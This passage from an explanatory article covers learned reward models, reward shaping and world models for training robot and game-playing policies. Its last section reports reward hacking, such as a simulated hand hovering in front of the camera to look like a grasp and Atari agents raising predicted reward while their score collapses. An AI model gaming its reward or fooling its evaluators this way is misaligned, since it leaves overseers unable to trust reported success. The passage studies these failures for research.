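Wu and colleagues updated the policy's own weights in simulation, using an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation). It estimates the advantage of each action, meaning how much better things went than expected. The estimate starts from the one-step surprise

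δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V is the estimated value, s the state before the action and s′ the state after it. If V(s) is 0.50, the reward is 0 and γV(s′) is 0.60, then δ is +0.10, so the action becomes more likely. PPO combines the surprises from several steps and limits how far one update can change an action's probability. It learns from fresh attempts and then discards them, which is affordable in a simulator but expensive on a real robot.

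### One score per attempt or one per frame

Lee and colleagues gave the robot its whole reward at the end of each attempt, which takes only one query to the reward model, with the complete video as input. The robot also gets no extra reward for appearing to do well partway through. But the algorithm then has to work out which of up to 70 steps contributed to the reward.

A score for every frame provides some of that information directly. To measure the benefit, Liang and colleagues trained simulated robots from scratch to close a drawer and a microwave door. They chose tasks that robots rewarded only for success eventually complete nearly 100% of the time, so that the comparison would measure learning speed. With progress scores from a version of Robometer that had not trained on these tasks, the robots needed a quarter to half as much practice as with the success-only reward. The experiment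 used five training runs per reward.

### Why not pay the progress score at every step?

If success ends the attempt, an agent that receives the progress score at every step earns the most reward by stopping just short of success, like the one holding a nearly folded towel in the first section. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, staying at 0.9 progress forever is worth 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 90, while finishing gives a reward of only 1. This advantage grows as γ approaches 1. Running every attempt for the same total time, even after success, fixes the problem because the agent then receives 1 per step once the towel is folded, but it wastes practice time.

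Liang and colleagues avoided the problem by subtracting 1 from the score at every step before success. A policy that hovers at a score of 0.9 then receives −0.1 per step, while the step that finishes the task receives about 1. For a task with two stages, they subtracted 2 during the first stage, so that even the worst step of the second stage is rewarded at least as much as the best step of the first. This method is simple and worked in their tests, but errors in the progress scores can still change which policy is best.

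Paying for changes in progress gives nothing for hovering, but Tan and colleagues show that this reward is still flawed. Write Φ(s) for the progress score of state s, so that the reward is Φ(s′) − Φ(s). In an endless attempt, its discounted return equals

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) × (Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …)

so the agent still does well by reaching a state with high progress and staying there.

The flaw matters when finishing is risky. For example, suppose a plug is held at the mouth of a socket, where progress is 0.9. Pushing completes the task 80% of the time, raising progress to 1. Otherwise the plug falls out of reach and progress drops to 0. Pushing therefore gives an average reward of 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = −0.10, while holding still gives 0. The best policy under this reward never pushes, although pushing is the only way to complete the task.

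### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell published a solution in 1999. The agent receives a reward for success, r_success, plus a slightly different payment for progress:

reward = r_success + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The only change is the γ in front of the new progress score, but it makes the payments cancel. Over three steps, the discounted progress payments are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

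Each score in the middle appears twice with opposite signs. Over T steps, the total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The last term depends only on the starting state, which the agent can't influence. If an attempt never ends, γᵀ shrinks to zero, and because progress never exceeds 1, the other term does too. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the policy that was best for the success reward alone is still the best. In any later state s, shaping likewise lowers Q by Φ(s) for every action, so the order of the actions stays the same.

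Real attempts end after finitely many steps, so the term γᵀΦ(s_T) does not vanish by itself. To keep the guarantee, the algorithm must set Φ to 0 at every terminal state, whether the attempt succeeded or failed. If progress was 0.9 just before the finishing step, that step then adds a reward of −0.9 to the success reward of 1. The −0.9 takes back what the robot received earlier for getting that far, so it is not a net penalty for finishing.

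In the plug example, pushing now gives a reward of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 if it works and −0.9 if it doesn't, which averages −0.10. Holding still gives 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.009 per step, for a discounted total of −0.9 if the attempt never ends. Pushing is better by 0.8, the same margin as under the success reward alone.

Without the rule for terminal states, a policy that always falls just short can score higher than one that sometimes succeeds. Suppose one policy always ends an attempt at 0.9 progress, and another succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise ends at 0. If the final progress scores count and discounting is negligible, the first policy scores 0.9. The second averages 0.4 × (1 + 1) = 0.8, because each success earns 1 for completing the task and 1 for full progress.

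The proof doesn't require Φ to be accurate, so a bad progress model can slow learning but can't change which policy is best. This guarantee doesn't cover the success reward. Robo-Dopamine uses the same reward model to detect success, treating the task as complete once estimated progress reaches 0.95. If the estimate reaches that threshold when the task isn't complete, the robot receives the full reward for a failure.

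### Results on real robots

Tan and colleagues tested Robo-Dopamine with this shaping on eight real tasks, including inserting a block, completing a circuit and capping a pen. A person could help during practice, and average success reached 95.2%. They report that practice took about 150 attempts, or one hour. But their results table counts only the attempts needed to reach 80% of the final success rate, so reaching 95% may have taken longer.

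Imitating 50 demonstrations gave 9.8% success, and reinforcement learning with a reward for success alone gave 68.0%. The success-only comparison used a different learning algorithm on the real robot, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. On ten simulated tasks, the final results were almost equal with progress rewards (81.0%) and without them (79.9%), but progress rewards reduced the practice needed from 560 attempts to 395. This fits the theory that shaping is meant to speed up learning without changing its goal.

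When Tan and colleagues removed the shaping used to reward progress, success on three real-robot tasks fell from 85.0% to 41.3%. Without it, the robot learned to reach states that were good enough and then stayed there.

Lee and colleagues compared learned rewards with a person's judgement. They used DSRL to improve a policy on two tasks that were new to it: putting a toy monkey on a towel and pulling open a drawer. Each run lasted 6,000 steps. The person gave 1 for success and 0 for failure, while the two models graded each attempt from 1 to 5. The table shows how often the policy succeeded in 20 trials per task.

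| Source of reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward's lead over Gemini on the monkey task is large enough that it probably isn't due to chance. RoboReward did worse than human-provided rewards on both tasks, but either gap could be due to chance, because the difference between 50% and 75% is only five trials. Even with human-provided rewards, a quarter of the monkey trials failed, so a perfect reward model would not have prevented every failure.

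In the dish-rack experiment, practice with Robometer raised success from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for practice with RoboReward 4B. Liang and colleagues then tried a two-stage task, putting a toy corn cob in a pot and then putting on the lid. Robometer triggered the move to the second stage. Practice with Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while practice with RoboReward left it at 20%. Each figure comes from 20 trials, which is enough to make the two-stage result convincing but not the difference between 85% and 55% in the dish-rack experiment.

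False successes explain much of the difference. RoboReward often gave the top grade when the robot picked up the wrong object or dropped the corn beside the pot. In the records of one comparison, it reported success correctly 6 times and wrongly 45 times, while all 18 of Robometer's reports of success were correct. Each false success rewarded the wrong behaviour and also ended the attempt or started the next stage. Lee and colleagues designed RoboReward to grade finished attempts, so this was a harder test for it than their own.

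### Learning from recordings

A reward model can also score existing recordings. The scores can serve as rewards for offline reinforcement learning, as weights for imitation, or as a filter for which recordings to imitate.

In offline reinforcement learning, if the algorithm overestimates the value of an action that isn't in the recorded data, the policy may choose that action. The algorithm can't correct the mistake by trying the action and seeing the result. Implicit Q-learning avoids this problem by evaluating only recorded actions.

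1. It fits Q(s, a) to r + γV(s′), as in online learning.
2. It fits V(s) to the better recorded actions. With u = Q(s, a) − V(s), the loss is 0.7 × u² if u is positive and 0.3 × u² if it is negative. If two equally common actions have Q values of 0 and 1, V settles at 0.7 instead of their average, 0.5.
3. It trains the policy to imitate each recorded action with weight e^(A/β), where A = Q − V is the advantage and β is a constant. With β = 1, the better action in this example gets a weight of 1.35 and the worse one 0.50.

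Reinforcement learning with a learned reward differs from copying the best recordings because the algorithm can combine parts of several recordings. If one failed attempt contains a good grasp and another recording shows a good placement from the same position, the policy can learn both.

Liang and colleagues tested this on a small robot arm of a type absent from Robometer's training data. The first task was putting bread in an oven, for which they recorded 30 successful and 45 failed attempts. The second was putting a red bowl on a blue plate in a cluttered scene, for which they recorded 20 successes and 15 failures, and the same numbers for two other tasks in that scene. With Robometer's rewards, the success rate was on average 2.4 times that of the better of two alternatives, RoboReward 4B and a reward for success alone.

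Robometer's rewards worked best with a discount factor γ of 0.9, the lowest value Liang and colleagues tried. At that setting, a reward 50 steps away counts for only 0.5% of its size, so a reward given only for success has little effect on the estimated value of early actions. At γ = 0.99 it counts for 61%, but estimates that include such distant rewards vary more. Progress scores let the algorithm learn from what happens soon after each action. Liang and colleagues picked the best γ and the best stage of training separately for each reward, so that unsuitable settings wouldn't put any method at a disadvantage.

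This experiment used the raw progress score as the reward at every step, which would encourage hovering in online training. The risk is smaller here because the policy can only imitate recorded actions, so it could learn to hover only from recordings of a hovering robot.

Weighting does not require estimating Q. It gives more influence to the parts of demonstrations where predicted progress is good, as SARM did for T-shirt folding. Wu and colleagues applied the same idea to four tasks on two types of robot and improved on plain imitation in all of them.

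Liang and colleagues used Robometer to filter 50 unlabelled recordings in which a two-armed robot did five tasks in random order. They cut the recordings into 615 segments, used Robometer to select the 100 that best fitted a written instruction, and trained a pretrained policy further on those. Its average success rate on stirring a pot and opening a drawer was 4.5 times that of a policy trained on segments chosen by the next-best method. The other methods also found many segments of the right task, but more of the segments they chose showed failed or clumsy attempts.

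### Telling the policy which actions were good

In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence had people judge whether each attempt succeeded, then trained a network on those outcomes to predict value. They didn't train a separate reward model. The policy is a vision-language-action model, a VLM extended to output robot movements.

The reward is −1 for every step before the end, 0 at the end of a successful attempt, and a large penalty at the end of a failed one. The value of a frame from a successful attempt is therefore minus the number of steps left. The network predicts each frame's value from the camera images and the written instruction. Because the data also include failures, the predicted value can fall when the robot makes a mistake.

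The change in predicted value shows which actions were better than expected. Over a stretch of N steps, the advantage is

A = (rewards during the N steps) + V(after) − V(before)

If the network predicts 500 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 420, then A = −50 − 420 + 500 = 30. The robot is 30 steps ahead of the prediction. Physical Intelligence's shorter account of the work, *π*0.6* (2025), gives the example of a robot that grips the coffee holder of an espresso machine at a bad angle and later can't insert it. A good value network marks the grip as the mistake, although the failure comes later.

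The policy then trains on all the recordings, good and bad, with an extra line of text in its input. The line is "Advantage: positive" if the action's advantage exceeded a threshold set for the task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. If a person took over to correct the robot, the correction counts as positive whatever its predicted advantage. At run time, the line is always "Advantage: positive".

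Bayes' rule explains why this improves the policy:

P(action | positive) = P(action) × P(positive | action) ÷ P(positive)

Suppose the recorded robot used grip A 30% of the time and grip B 70%, and the label was positive for 80% of A grips and 20% of B grips. Among the positive examples, A accounts for 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.14) = 63%. A policy that has learned these proportions will choose A about twice as often as the recorded robot did when given the "positive" label as input. The policy then collects new attempts, and the value network and policy train again on the larger dataset.

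Practice on the robot more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model trained on demonstrations of the task. The success rate was about 90% or higher on espresso, box assembly, and folding T-shirts and shorts, but lower on varied laundry, which the team measured with button-up shirts. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without a break and folded clothes in an unfamiliar home for over two hours. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) presented the method at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems and reported the same main gains.

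Some of these gains came from human corrections during practice, but two experiments used no corrections. In one, with T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts raised successes per hour by 50%. In the other, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time.

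The team also trained policies on the same recordings with PPO and with weighted imitation, but both completed far fewer folds per hour. PPO needs the probability of each action, which is hard to compute for a policy that refines noise into movements, and it was stable only with very small updates. Weighted imitation succeeded reasonably often but produced slower policies. Amin and colleagues argue that it wastes data by giving poor actions little weight, whereas their policy also learns from poor actions what to avoid.

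The method still needs people to judge attempts and reset the scene. A reward model could judge the attempts instead, but it would have to recognise success far more reliably than RoboReward did in the dish-rack test.

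## How can an agent plan or practise inside a learned world model?

The methods in the previous section scored attempts that a robot had already made. With a world model, an agent can also score attempts it hasn't made. A world model is a network that takes recent observations and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the agent will observe next, often as video. A reward model that scores video can score these predicted videos too.

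An agent can use a learned world model to plan by imagining several action sequences before each move and carrying out the one with the highest score. It can also use the model to practise, with a reinforcement learning algorithm training a policy entirely on attempts inside the model. The finished policy acts without imagining anything, so practice needs the computation for imagining only during training, whereas planning needs it at every move.

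### Planning with three candidates

Suppose a robot is partway through folding a towel, at a predicted progress of 0.40, and the planner considers three sequences of three steps each. The world model predicts the frames each sequence would produce, and the reward model scores those frames.

| Candidate | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: grip both corners, lift them, lay them on the far edge | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
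| B: push the near edge forward three times | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| C: drag one corner across in three short pulls | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

A planner that looked only one step ahead would choose B, which soon bunches the towel up, but this one looks three steps ahead and chooses A. The robot then carries out only the first step of A, takes a new picture and plans again with new candidates. If a corner has slipped out of the gripper, the new picture shows it, so the next plan starts from the towel's actual state rather than the predicted one. Engineers call this loop model predictive control.

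Real planners evaluate many more candidates. A common procedure, the cross-entropy method, samples a large batch of random action sequences, keeps the best few, samples the next batch near those, and repeats.

### DVD: is this the same task?

*Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos* (Chen, Nair and Finn, 2021) specifies a task with one video of a person doing it. The planner searches the robot's imagined futures for the one that most resembles the video. At the time, there were no reward models that could score any video against a written instruction.

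The reward model, called DVD, is a discriminator R that takes two videos and outputs the probability that they show the same task. Each training example has three videos. Videos d and d′ show the same task, and d″ shows a different one. The loss is

−log R(d, d′) − log(1 − R(d, d″))

If R gives 0.8 to the matching pair and 0.3 to the other, the loss is 0.22 + 0.36 = 0.58. Training requires only task names as labels. The human clips came already labelled from a public collection that sorts everyday actions into 174 categories, such as closing something or pushing something from left to right. The researchers added 120 robot demonstrations for each of three simulated tasks, and each video in a training example had a 50% chance of showing a robot. Because human and robot videos look so different, the discriminator had to match them by what happens in them.

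In the simulated tests, the robot tried three tasks that were not in the discriminator's training data. Random actions succeeded 20% of the time. Planning with a discriminator trained only on robot video succeeded 33% of the time, and adding human clips of nine tasks raised this to 55%.

On a real robot, the version with clips of six human tasks closed a toy kitchen door in 13 of 20 trials and pushed a tissue box to the left, a new task, in 14 of 20. Without human clips, the robot succeeded in 5 and 6 trials, about the same as with random actions. The versions with nine or twelve human tasks succeeded in only 9 to 11. The best of several versions will look a little better than it is, so 13 and 14 are probably a little high.

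DVD still needed a world model trained on data that the robot collected on its own in each new scene. The discriminator that supplied its reward was also never taught to tell closing a door from almost closing it, because every mismatched training pair came from two different tasks. This matters less for the coarse movements used in all the tests.

### Planning with a general reward model

Robometer was also trained on failed attempts, and it takes a written instruction. Liang and colleagues combined it with DreamZero, a world model that generates a short video of the robot's future together with the actions that would produce it. Each video covers 1.6 seconds and 24 actions. Normally the robot carries out the actions from the first video DreamZero generates. In the combined system, DreamZero generates six videos, Robometer predicts the progress at the end of each, and the robot carries out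 the actions from the video with the highest predicted progress.

The task was to put an ice cream cone on a pink plate in a scene crowded with plates of other colours. DreamZero alone usually chose the wrong plate and succeeded in two of ten trials. With Robometer's ranking, it succeeded in seven of ten. This result is promising but limited, since it comes from a single task with few trials.

The gain is about as large as this method could deliver. If each future independently had a 20% chance of heading for the right plate, at least one of six would do so 74% of the time. Robometer can only rank the futures that the world model generates, so it could not have helped on a task that DreamZero never got right.

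Choosing each set of 24 actions was also slow, taking about 28 seconds on a powerful GPU. Robometer accounted for at most one of those seconds. Each attempt therefore took around three minutes to produce perhaps ten seconds of movement.

### Practising inside the model: Dreamer 4

A policy trained in imagination avoids this delay. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes the most thoroughly documented example, Dreamer 4, which was trained to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft. A player has to gather wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone for a better one, then mine and smelt iron for a third before digging for diamonds. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 had to learn this from recordings, without playing the game during training.

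The recordings contained 2,541 hours of play by paid contractors, with their mouse and keyboard actions and a log of game events. Training had three phases.

**Learning to predict video.** One network compresses each frame into a set of numbers. A second network learns to predict the next frame's numbers from the earlier frames and actions. The second network starts from random noise and refines it in four passes, which is fast enough to generate 21 frames per second on one GPU. To test the world model, a person attempted 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or rowing a boat. They completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model that the researchers tested.

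**Learning the tasks and their rewards.** The researchers defined 20 tasks, such as mining a log, crafting an iron pickaxe and mining a diamond. The reward is 1 when the event log records that the player has done the task and 0 otherwise, so nobody had to watch the videos and label them. They then added two small output networks, or heads, to the world model. The policy head predicts the player's actions and the reward head predicts the rewards, for the current step t and the next eight:

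loss = −Σ log p(action at step t + n | h) − Σ log p(reward at step t + n | h), with n from 0 to 8

Here h is the network's summary of the game so far and of the current task. The first sum is the behavioural cloning loss. The second is the reward loss, which works like the cross-entropy losses for success labels.

**Reinforcement learning in imagination.** The world model starts from a moment in the recordings and continues it, with the policy head choosing the actions. The reward head scores every imagined frame, and a new value head estimates the rewards that would follow after the imagined part ends. The algorithm then uses the value head's estimates to compute the advantage of each action. It puts the steps with an advantage of zero or more in a set D⁺ and the others in a set D⁻, and changes the policy π to minimise

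(1 − α) × average of log π(a | s) over D⁻ − α × average of log π(a | s) over D⁺ + β × average of KL(π ‖ π₀)

With α = 0.5, the first two terms make actions from D⁻ less likely and actions from D⁺ more likely, with equal weight. Only the sign of the advantage counts, so tasks with larger returns don't dominate.

The last term penalises the new policy for departing from the behaviour in the data. π₀ is a frozen copy of the cloned policy, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's action probabilities have moved from it. Suppose there are two possible actions and the new policy chooses the second 90% of the time. If the cloned policy chose it 10% of the time, the divergence is 1.76, and with β = 0.3 the penalty is 0.53. If the cloned policy chose it 0.1% of the time, the penalty is 1.77. The world model was trained on few examples of actions that players almost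 never took, so the penalty is highest roughly where its predictions are least reliable.

The table gives the percentage of 1,000 one-hour games, each in a new random world, in which an agent reached each milestone.

| Milestone | Cloning from scratch | Cloning after video prediction | After practice in imagination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 26.5 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
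| Iron ingot | 4.3 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to find diamonds using only recordings. Its success rate was low, at 0.7%, but seven games in a thousand against none is unlikely to be luck. Practice in imagination also cut the agent's average time to an iron pickaxe from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. More than half of the improvement in the iron pickaxe rate came from starting with a network that had learned to predict video, before any reinforcement learning.

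During the test, the agent followed a fixed list of 25 instructions, beginning with ten logs and twenty planks, rather than working out the route to diamonds itself. It needed something like this because the discount factor was 0.997 per step. At 20 steps per second, a reward one minute away counts for less than 3% of its size, and a diamond 20 minutes away counts for practically nothing. The event log automatically supplied earlier rewards for the intermediate tasks. A robot folding laundry has no such log, so a person or a reward model would have to supply those rewards.

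### How many recordings need actions?

Most internet video shows what happened but not which buttons or motors caused it. Hafner and colleagues therefore tested how much of the training video needs recorded actions. They trained the world model on all 2,541 hours but hid the actions for most of them, replacing them with a learned placeholder. They then gave the model 16 seconds of unfamiliar play and the player's next actions, and compared its prediction of the next 16 frames with the real ones.

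In the table, 0% is the accuracy of a model that had no actions and 100% is the accuracy of a model that had all of them. PSNR compares images pixel by pixel, and SSIM compares their local structure.

| Recordings with actions | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 53% | 75% |
| 100 hours | 85% | 100% |

Just 4% of the actions gave most of the benefit, probably because video without actions already teaches the model most of what it needs. After training on thousands of hours of video, the model can predict that the view may turn left or right and that a block under a pickaxe may crack, but it needs the actions to predict which of these will happen next. There are few actions to learn, since the game uses 23 keys and buttons and the researchers sorted mouse movements into 121 types. The D key moves the player sideways in both forests and deserts, so the model doesn't need examples from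 every place.

A second experiment tested this last point. Minecraft has two regions that look nothing like the ordinary world: the Nether, full of lava and red rock, and the End, with yellow ground and black towers. The researchers trained a model on video from all regions but gave it action labels only for the ordinary world. In the Nether and the End, it reached 76% on PSNR and 80% on SSIM. It needed the unlabelled video, because a model that had never seen the Nether made poor predictions there.

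These experiments concern dynamics, meaning what happens next, and don't measure how many reward labels an agent needs. The test involved no rewards and no policy, and the diamond agent trained with the complete event log. The results therefore don't show that a reward model also needs labels for only 4% of its video. Unlike the meaning of a key, which is the same in every scene, what counts as a good result changes with every task. The test also covered only predictions of less than a second, which gives small errors little time to grow.

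### Correcting a robot's failures

A failed attempt shows a robot what went wrong but not what would have worked. In *Learning from Failure*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a world model to simulate alternatives to a robot's failed attempts, then trained the robot on the best ones.

The system has a policy, a world model and a value model, all of which were first trained on about a million samples of human video. To make human and robot data compatible, it describes every action by the position and angle of the wrist and how far the hand is closed. The world model predicts image features and the movement of points in space, which takes far less computation than generating video. The value model learned from outcomes. The last frame of a recording gets +1 for success or −1 for failure, and earlier frames get the same number discounted by their distance from the end. The robot then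 made about 400 short attempts on its own over three hours, to adapt the world model and the value model to its body.

For each new task, the policy was trained on 25 demonstrations and then attempted the task 20 times. A person reset the scene and recorded whether each attempt succeeded. The system then processed the failures.

1. Take a moment from a failed attempt and find a moment from a successful one with a similar value and a similar image. If nothing is close enough, skip it.
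2. Generate several candidate actions, each a mixture of what the policy would do at the two moments.
3. Predict the result of each candidate with the world model, and score it with the value model.
4. Put the highest-scoring candidate in the training data in place of the action that failed.

The policy then trained on the successes and the corrected failures, and the robot made another 20 attempts. After two rounds, the average success rate on seven tasks with two types of robot rose from 40% to 81%, with 15 trials per task. The tasks included putting socks in a drawer and taking a drink out of a microwave.

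The team also tested the rankings directly, which few projects of this kind do. They put the robot back into 30 situations where it had failed and had it try the highest-ranked, middle and lowest-ranked candidates. It recovered 19 times with the highest-ranked candidate, 10 times with the middle one and once with the lowest. The rankings are therefore informative, although the highest-ranked candidate still failed in 11 of the 30 situations.

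Corrections had to be ranked well to help. On the five tasks with the first robot, training without any corrections gave 63% success. Adding the highest-ranked corrections raised this to 85%, while adding corrections picked at random from the same candidates lowered it to 52%. Replacing the human video with an equal amount of robot recordings lowered the final success rate to 61%. The researchers suggest that this was because the human videos covered more objects and rooms.

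The main weakness was unrecoverable failures. In eight of the failed attempts the team examined, the scene had changed so that the robot could no longer complete the task. The checks in step 1 should have excluded these moments, but 18% of the frames passed and became training examples. They made up only 7% of all corrections, so they probably did little harm here.

*DexWAC* (November 2026) trains a single network for dexterous robots that includes a policy, a world model and a value estimate. The network can be used both to plan, by ranking candidate actions before the robot moves, and to practise, by training the policy on imagined attempts.

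### When both models are wrong

An imagined attempt can score too high because the world model predicts something that wouldn't happen, or because the reward function assigns the wrong reward to what the model predicts.

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the first kind, in which the world model predicted a successful grasp but the real robot failed to grasp the object. A perfect reward model wouldn't help here, because the predicted video does show a success. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) gives an example of the second kind from a text adventure game, where a language model served as the world model and also produced the score. When the policy tried to dance in a closet, the world model correctly treated this as impossible but still added ten points to the score, and the policy tried singing on its next move.

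Errors like these don't average out, because planning and reinforcement learning both search for high scores, and an undeserved high score is as easy to find as a deserved one. Suppose 100 candidate plans would all really end at a progress of 0.5, and the world model adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each score. The highest-scoring plan will then score about 0.75 on average. If the reward model adds independent errors of the same size, the highest score will average about 0.85. The chosen plan is no better than the others, and its score is highest only because its combined errors are the largest overestimate. With more candidates, that overestimate grows.

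Reward-model errors and world-model errors also grow differently with how far ahead the agent looks. Let H = 1 / (1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that count, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the highest possible return is H. A reward model that is wrong by up to e at each step can shift a return by up to H × e. Let δ be the world model's largest error in the probability of any outcome of a single step. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that, if the reward is correct, the world model can't reverse the order of two policies by a margin of more than about H² × δ.

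| | Highest return | Reward wrong by 0.01 per step | World model wrong by 0.001 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 (H = 10) | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| γ = 0.99 (H = 100) | 100 | 1 | 10 |

The reward error stays at 1% of the highest return, while the world model's error rises from 1% to 10% of it. One wrong prediction puts the agent in the wrong imagined state, and every later reward depends on that state. These figures are worst cases, and the proof covers only worlds with finitely many states, but they explain why long imagined attempts are risky even with a good world model.

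The same paper also shows that a world model essentially can't be imperfect but safe, where "safe" means that it never ranks the worse of two policies higher. If the agent can adjust its action probabilities freely, any world model that doesn't rank all policies exactly as reality does will reverse the order of at least one pair, even if the agent considers only nearly optimal policies. The theorem doesn't show that the reversal is large or that training will find it, so in practice we need to know how large the reversals are.

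A world model trained mostly on successful demonstrations tends to predict success whatever the robot does. *GroundedDream* (2026) ran policies of different quality in a simulator and in several world models. Two of the world models overestimated success, most of all for the weaker policies, which made good and bad policies look more alike than they were. In Dreamer 4, half of Hafner and colleagues' training clips showed a player completing one of the 20 tasks. They excluded those clips from the world model's training in the later phases because the clips would have made its predictions too optimistic.

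Another defence is to keep imagined attempts short. Jiang and colleagues trained robot policies inside a video world model, where a small classifier provided the reward by recognising success. They started many of the imagined attempts near the moments when the policy tended to fail, so the predictions had less time to drift. After a first round of training, they collected new attempts with the improved policy and used them to update the world model, because the policy had begun to do things that the original data didn't contain.

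In simulation, they allowed each method 2,500 attempts outside the world model for each group of tasks. Ordinary online reinforcement learning raised average success from 40.5% to 44.6%, and their method raised it to 69.5%. On one real robot, success on three tasks rose from 51% to 80%. On a second, less precise robot, it rose only from 16% to 29%, and towel folding went from three successes in 30 trials to six, which could be chance.

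The ETH Zurich experiments also support using short predictions. Each correction is based on a prediction covering a single set of 30 actions, always starting from a situation that really occurred. When the team instead used the same models and recordings to imagine further attempts by the policy and trained on the most promising ones, success reached 71%, compared with 85% using the corrections. But short predictions can't repair a mistake that takes a long series of movements to undo.

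Researchers can also measure the combined error directly by replaying a known failure in the world model and checking whether the reward model labels it a success. *Rollback* (2026) replayed eight failed attempts by a real robot to extract a block, five times each, and found no false successes in the 40 replays. In a tabletop curling task, however, the world model sometimes added stones that weren't there, which changed the score of the shot. The block test is also easier than it looks, because the replayed actions came from ordinary failures, whereas a policy trained inside a world model has had thousands of chances to find actions that the two models get wrong.

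## What goes wrong when a policy is optimised against a learned reward?

Reinforcement learning makes any behaviour with a high predicted reward more likely, even when the prediction is wrong. Training therefore leads a policy towards the reward model's errors, whether the robot practises in a world model or in the real world. Suppose an attempt to fold a towel can end in 1,000 ways. The reward model correctly gives 0.9 to a neat fold and less to 998 other endings, but it gives 0.95 to a towel draped over the camera. The model is right about 99.9% of the endings, yet the policy that maximises predicted reward drapes the towel over the camera every time. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high predicted reward without doing the intended task.

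Errors in the learned reward tend to occur in situations the labelled video doesn't cover, where no labels have corrected the model's predictions. As the policy improves, it moves into these situations, a problem known as distribution shift. But reward hacking can also start with wrong labels or with something the camera doesn't show, and these problems need different remedies.

### When labelling stops too early

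The endless Pong rallies described in the first section came from an experiment in which Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start, using 700 simulated labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. The researchers think the agents did poorly because the policy's behaviour changes during training, so the model learns only part of the true reward from early clips. An untrained Pong player loses most points, so its clips probably contain many examples of what to avoid and hardly any of what to aim for.

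Fresh labels don't help if the behaviour also fools the annotator. OpenAI's announcement of the 2017 work described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to hover between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp from that angle. Labelling more clips from the same camera would have reinforced this behaviour, but a second camera could have exposed it.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues studied the problem in nine games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). Their agent first imitated a few games played by an expert, then practised with a reward model trained on comparisons of 1.7-second clips. The reward model received 500 comparisons at the start and 6,300 more during training, which would take annotators about nine hours at their usual pace. In most experiments, a program made the comparisons using the game's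 true score. Combining imitation with the reward model beat imitation alone in at least seven games and reached superhuman scores in Pong and Enduro.

The researchers then took the reward model from the best run of each game, froze it and trained a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original ones in any game, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, and its game score collapsed while its predicted reward kept rising.

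Such agents can exploit errors in the timing of the learned reward. A comparison shows that something good happened in a clip but not exactly when. If the model gives its reward slightly before the agent picks up a key, for instance, the agent could collect that reward repeatedly by approaching the key and backing away. When labelling continued during training, annotators could mark such behaviour as bad once it became common. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. Even with fresh labels, however, predicted reward sometimes rose temporarily at the expense of the score.

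Human annotators introduced other errors. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised dying, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they valued hitting the ball more than scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. In these cases the reward model had learned what the annotators taught it, so more labels of the same kind would not have helped.

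### Accurate on the test, wrong in use

A reward model can fail even when it is trained on many correct labels. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* on three simulated tasks: moving a robot arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch on a person's arm. The reward models received measurements such as positions and joint speeds instead of video, which made it easier to identify what the models had learned.

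The researchers generated attempts of varying quality by mixing random actions into a skilled policy's behaviour. They trained each reward model on 52,326 comparisons based on the true reward. On unseen comparisons, the models picked the better attempt 93% to 98% of the time. The table shows results, averaged over three runs, for policies trained on the learned reward and policies trained on the true one.

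| Task | Policy trained on | Predicted reward | True reward | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | Learned reward | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10% |
| Reaching | True reward | 3.4 | −5.6 | 83% |
| Feeding | Learned reward | 277.2 | −27.4 | 60% |
| Feeding | True reward | 124.0 | 128.9 | 99% |
| Scratching | Learned reward | 16.6 | −47.2 | 1% |
| Scratching | True reward | 10.3 | 248.4 | 97% |

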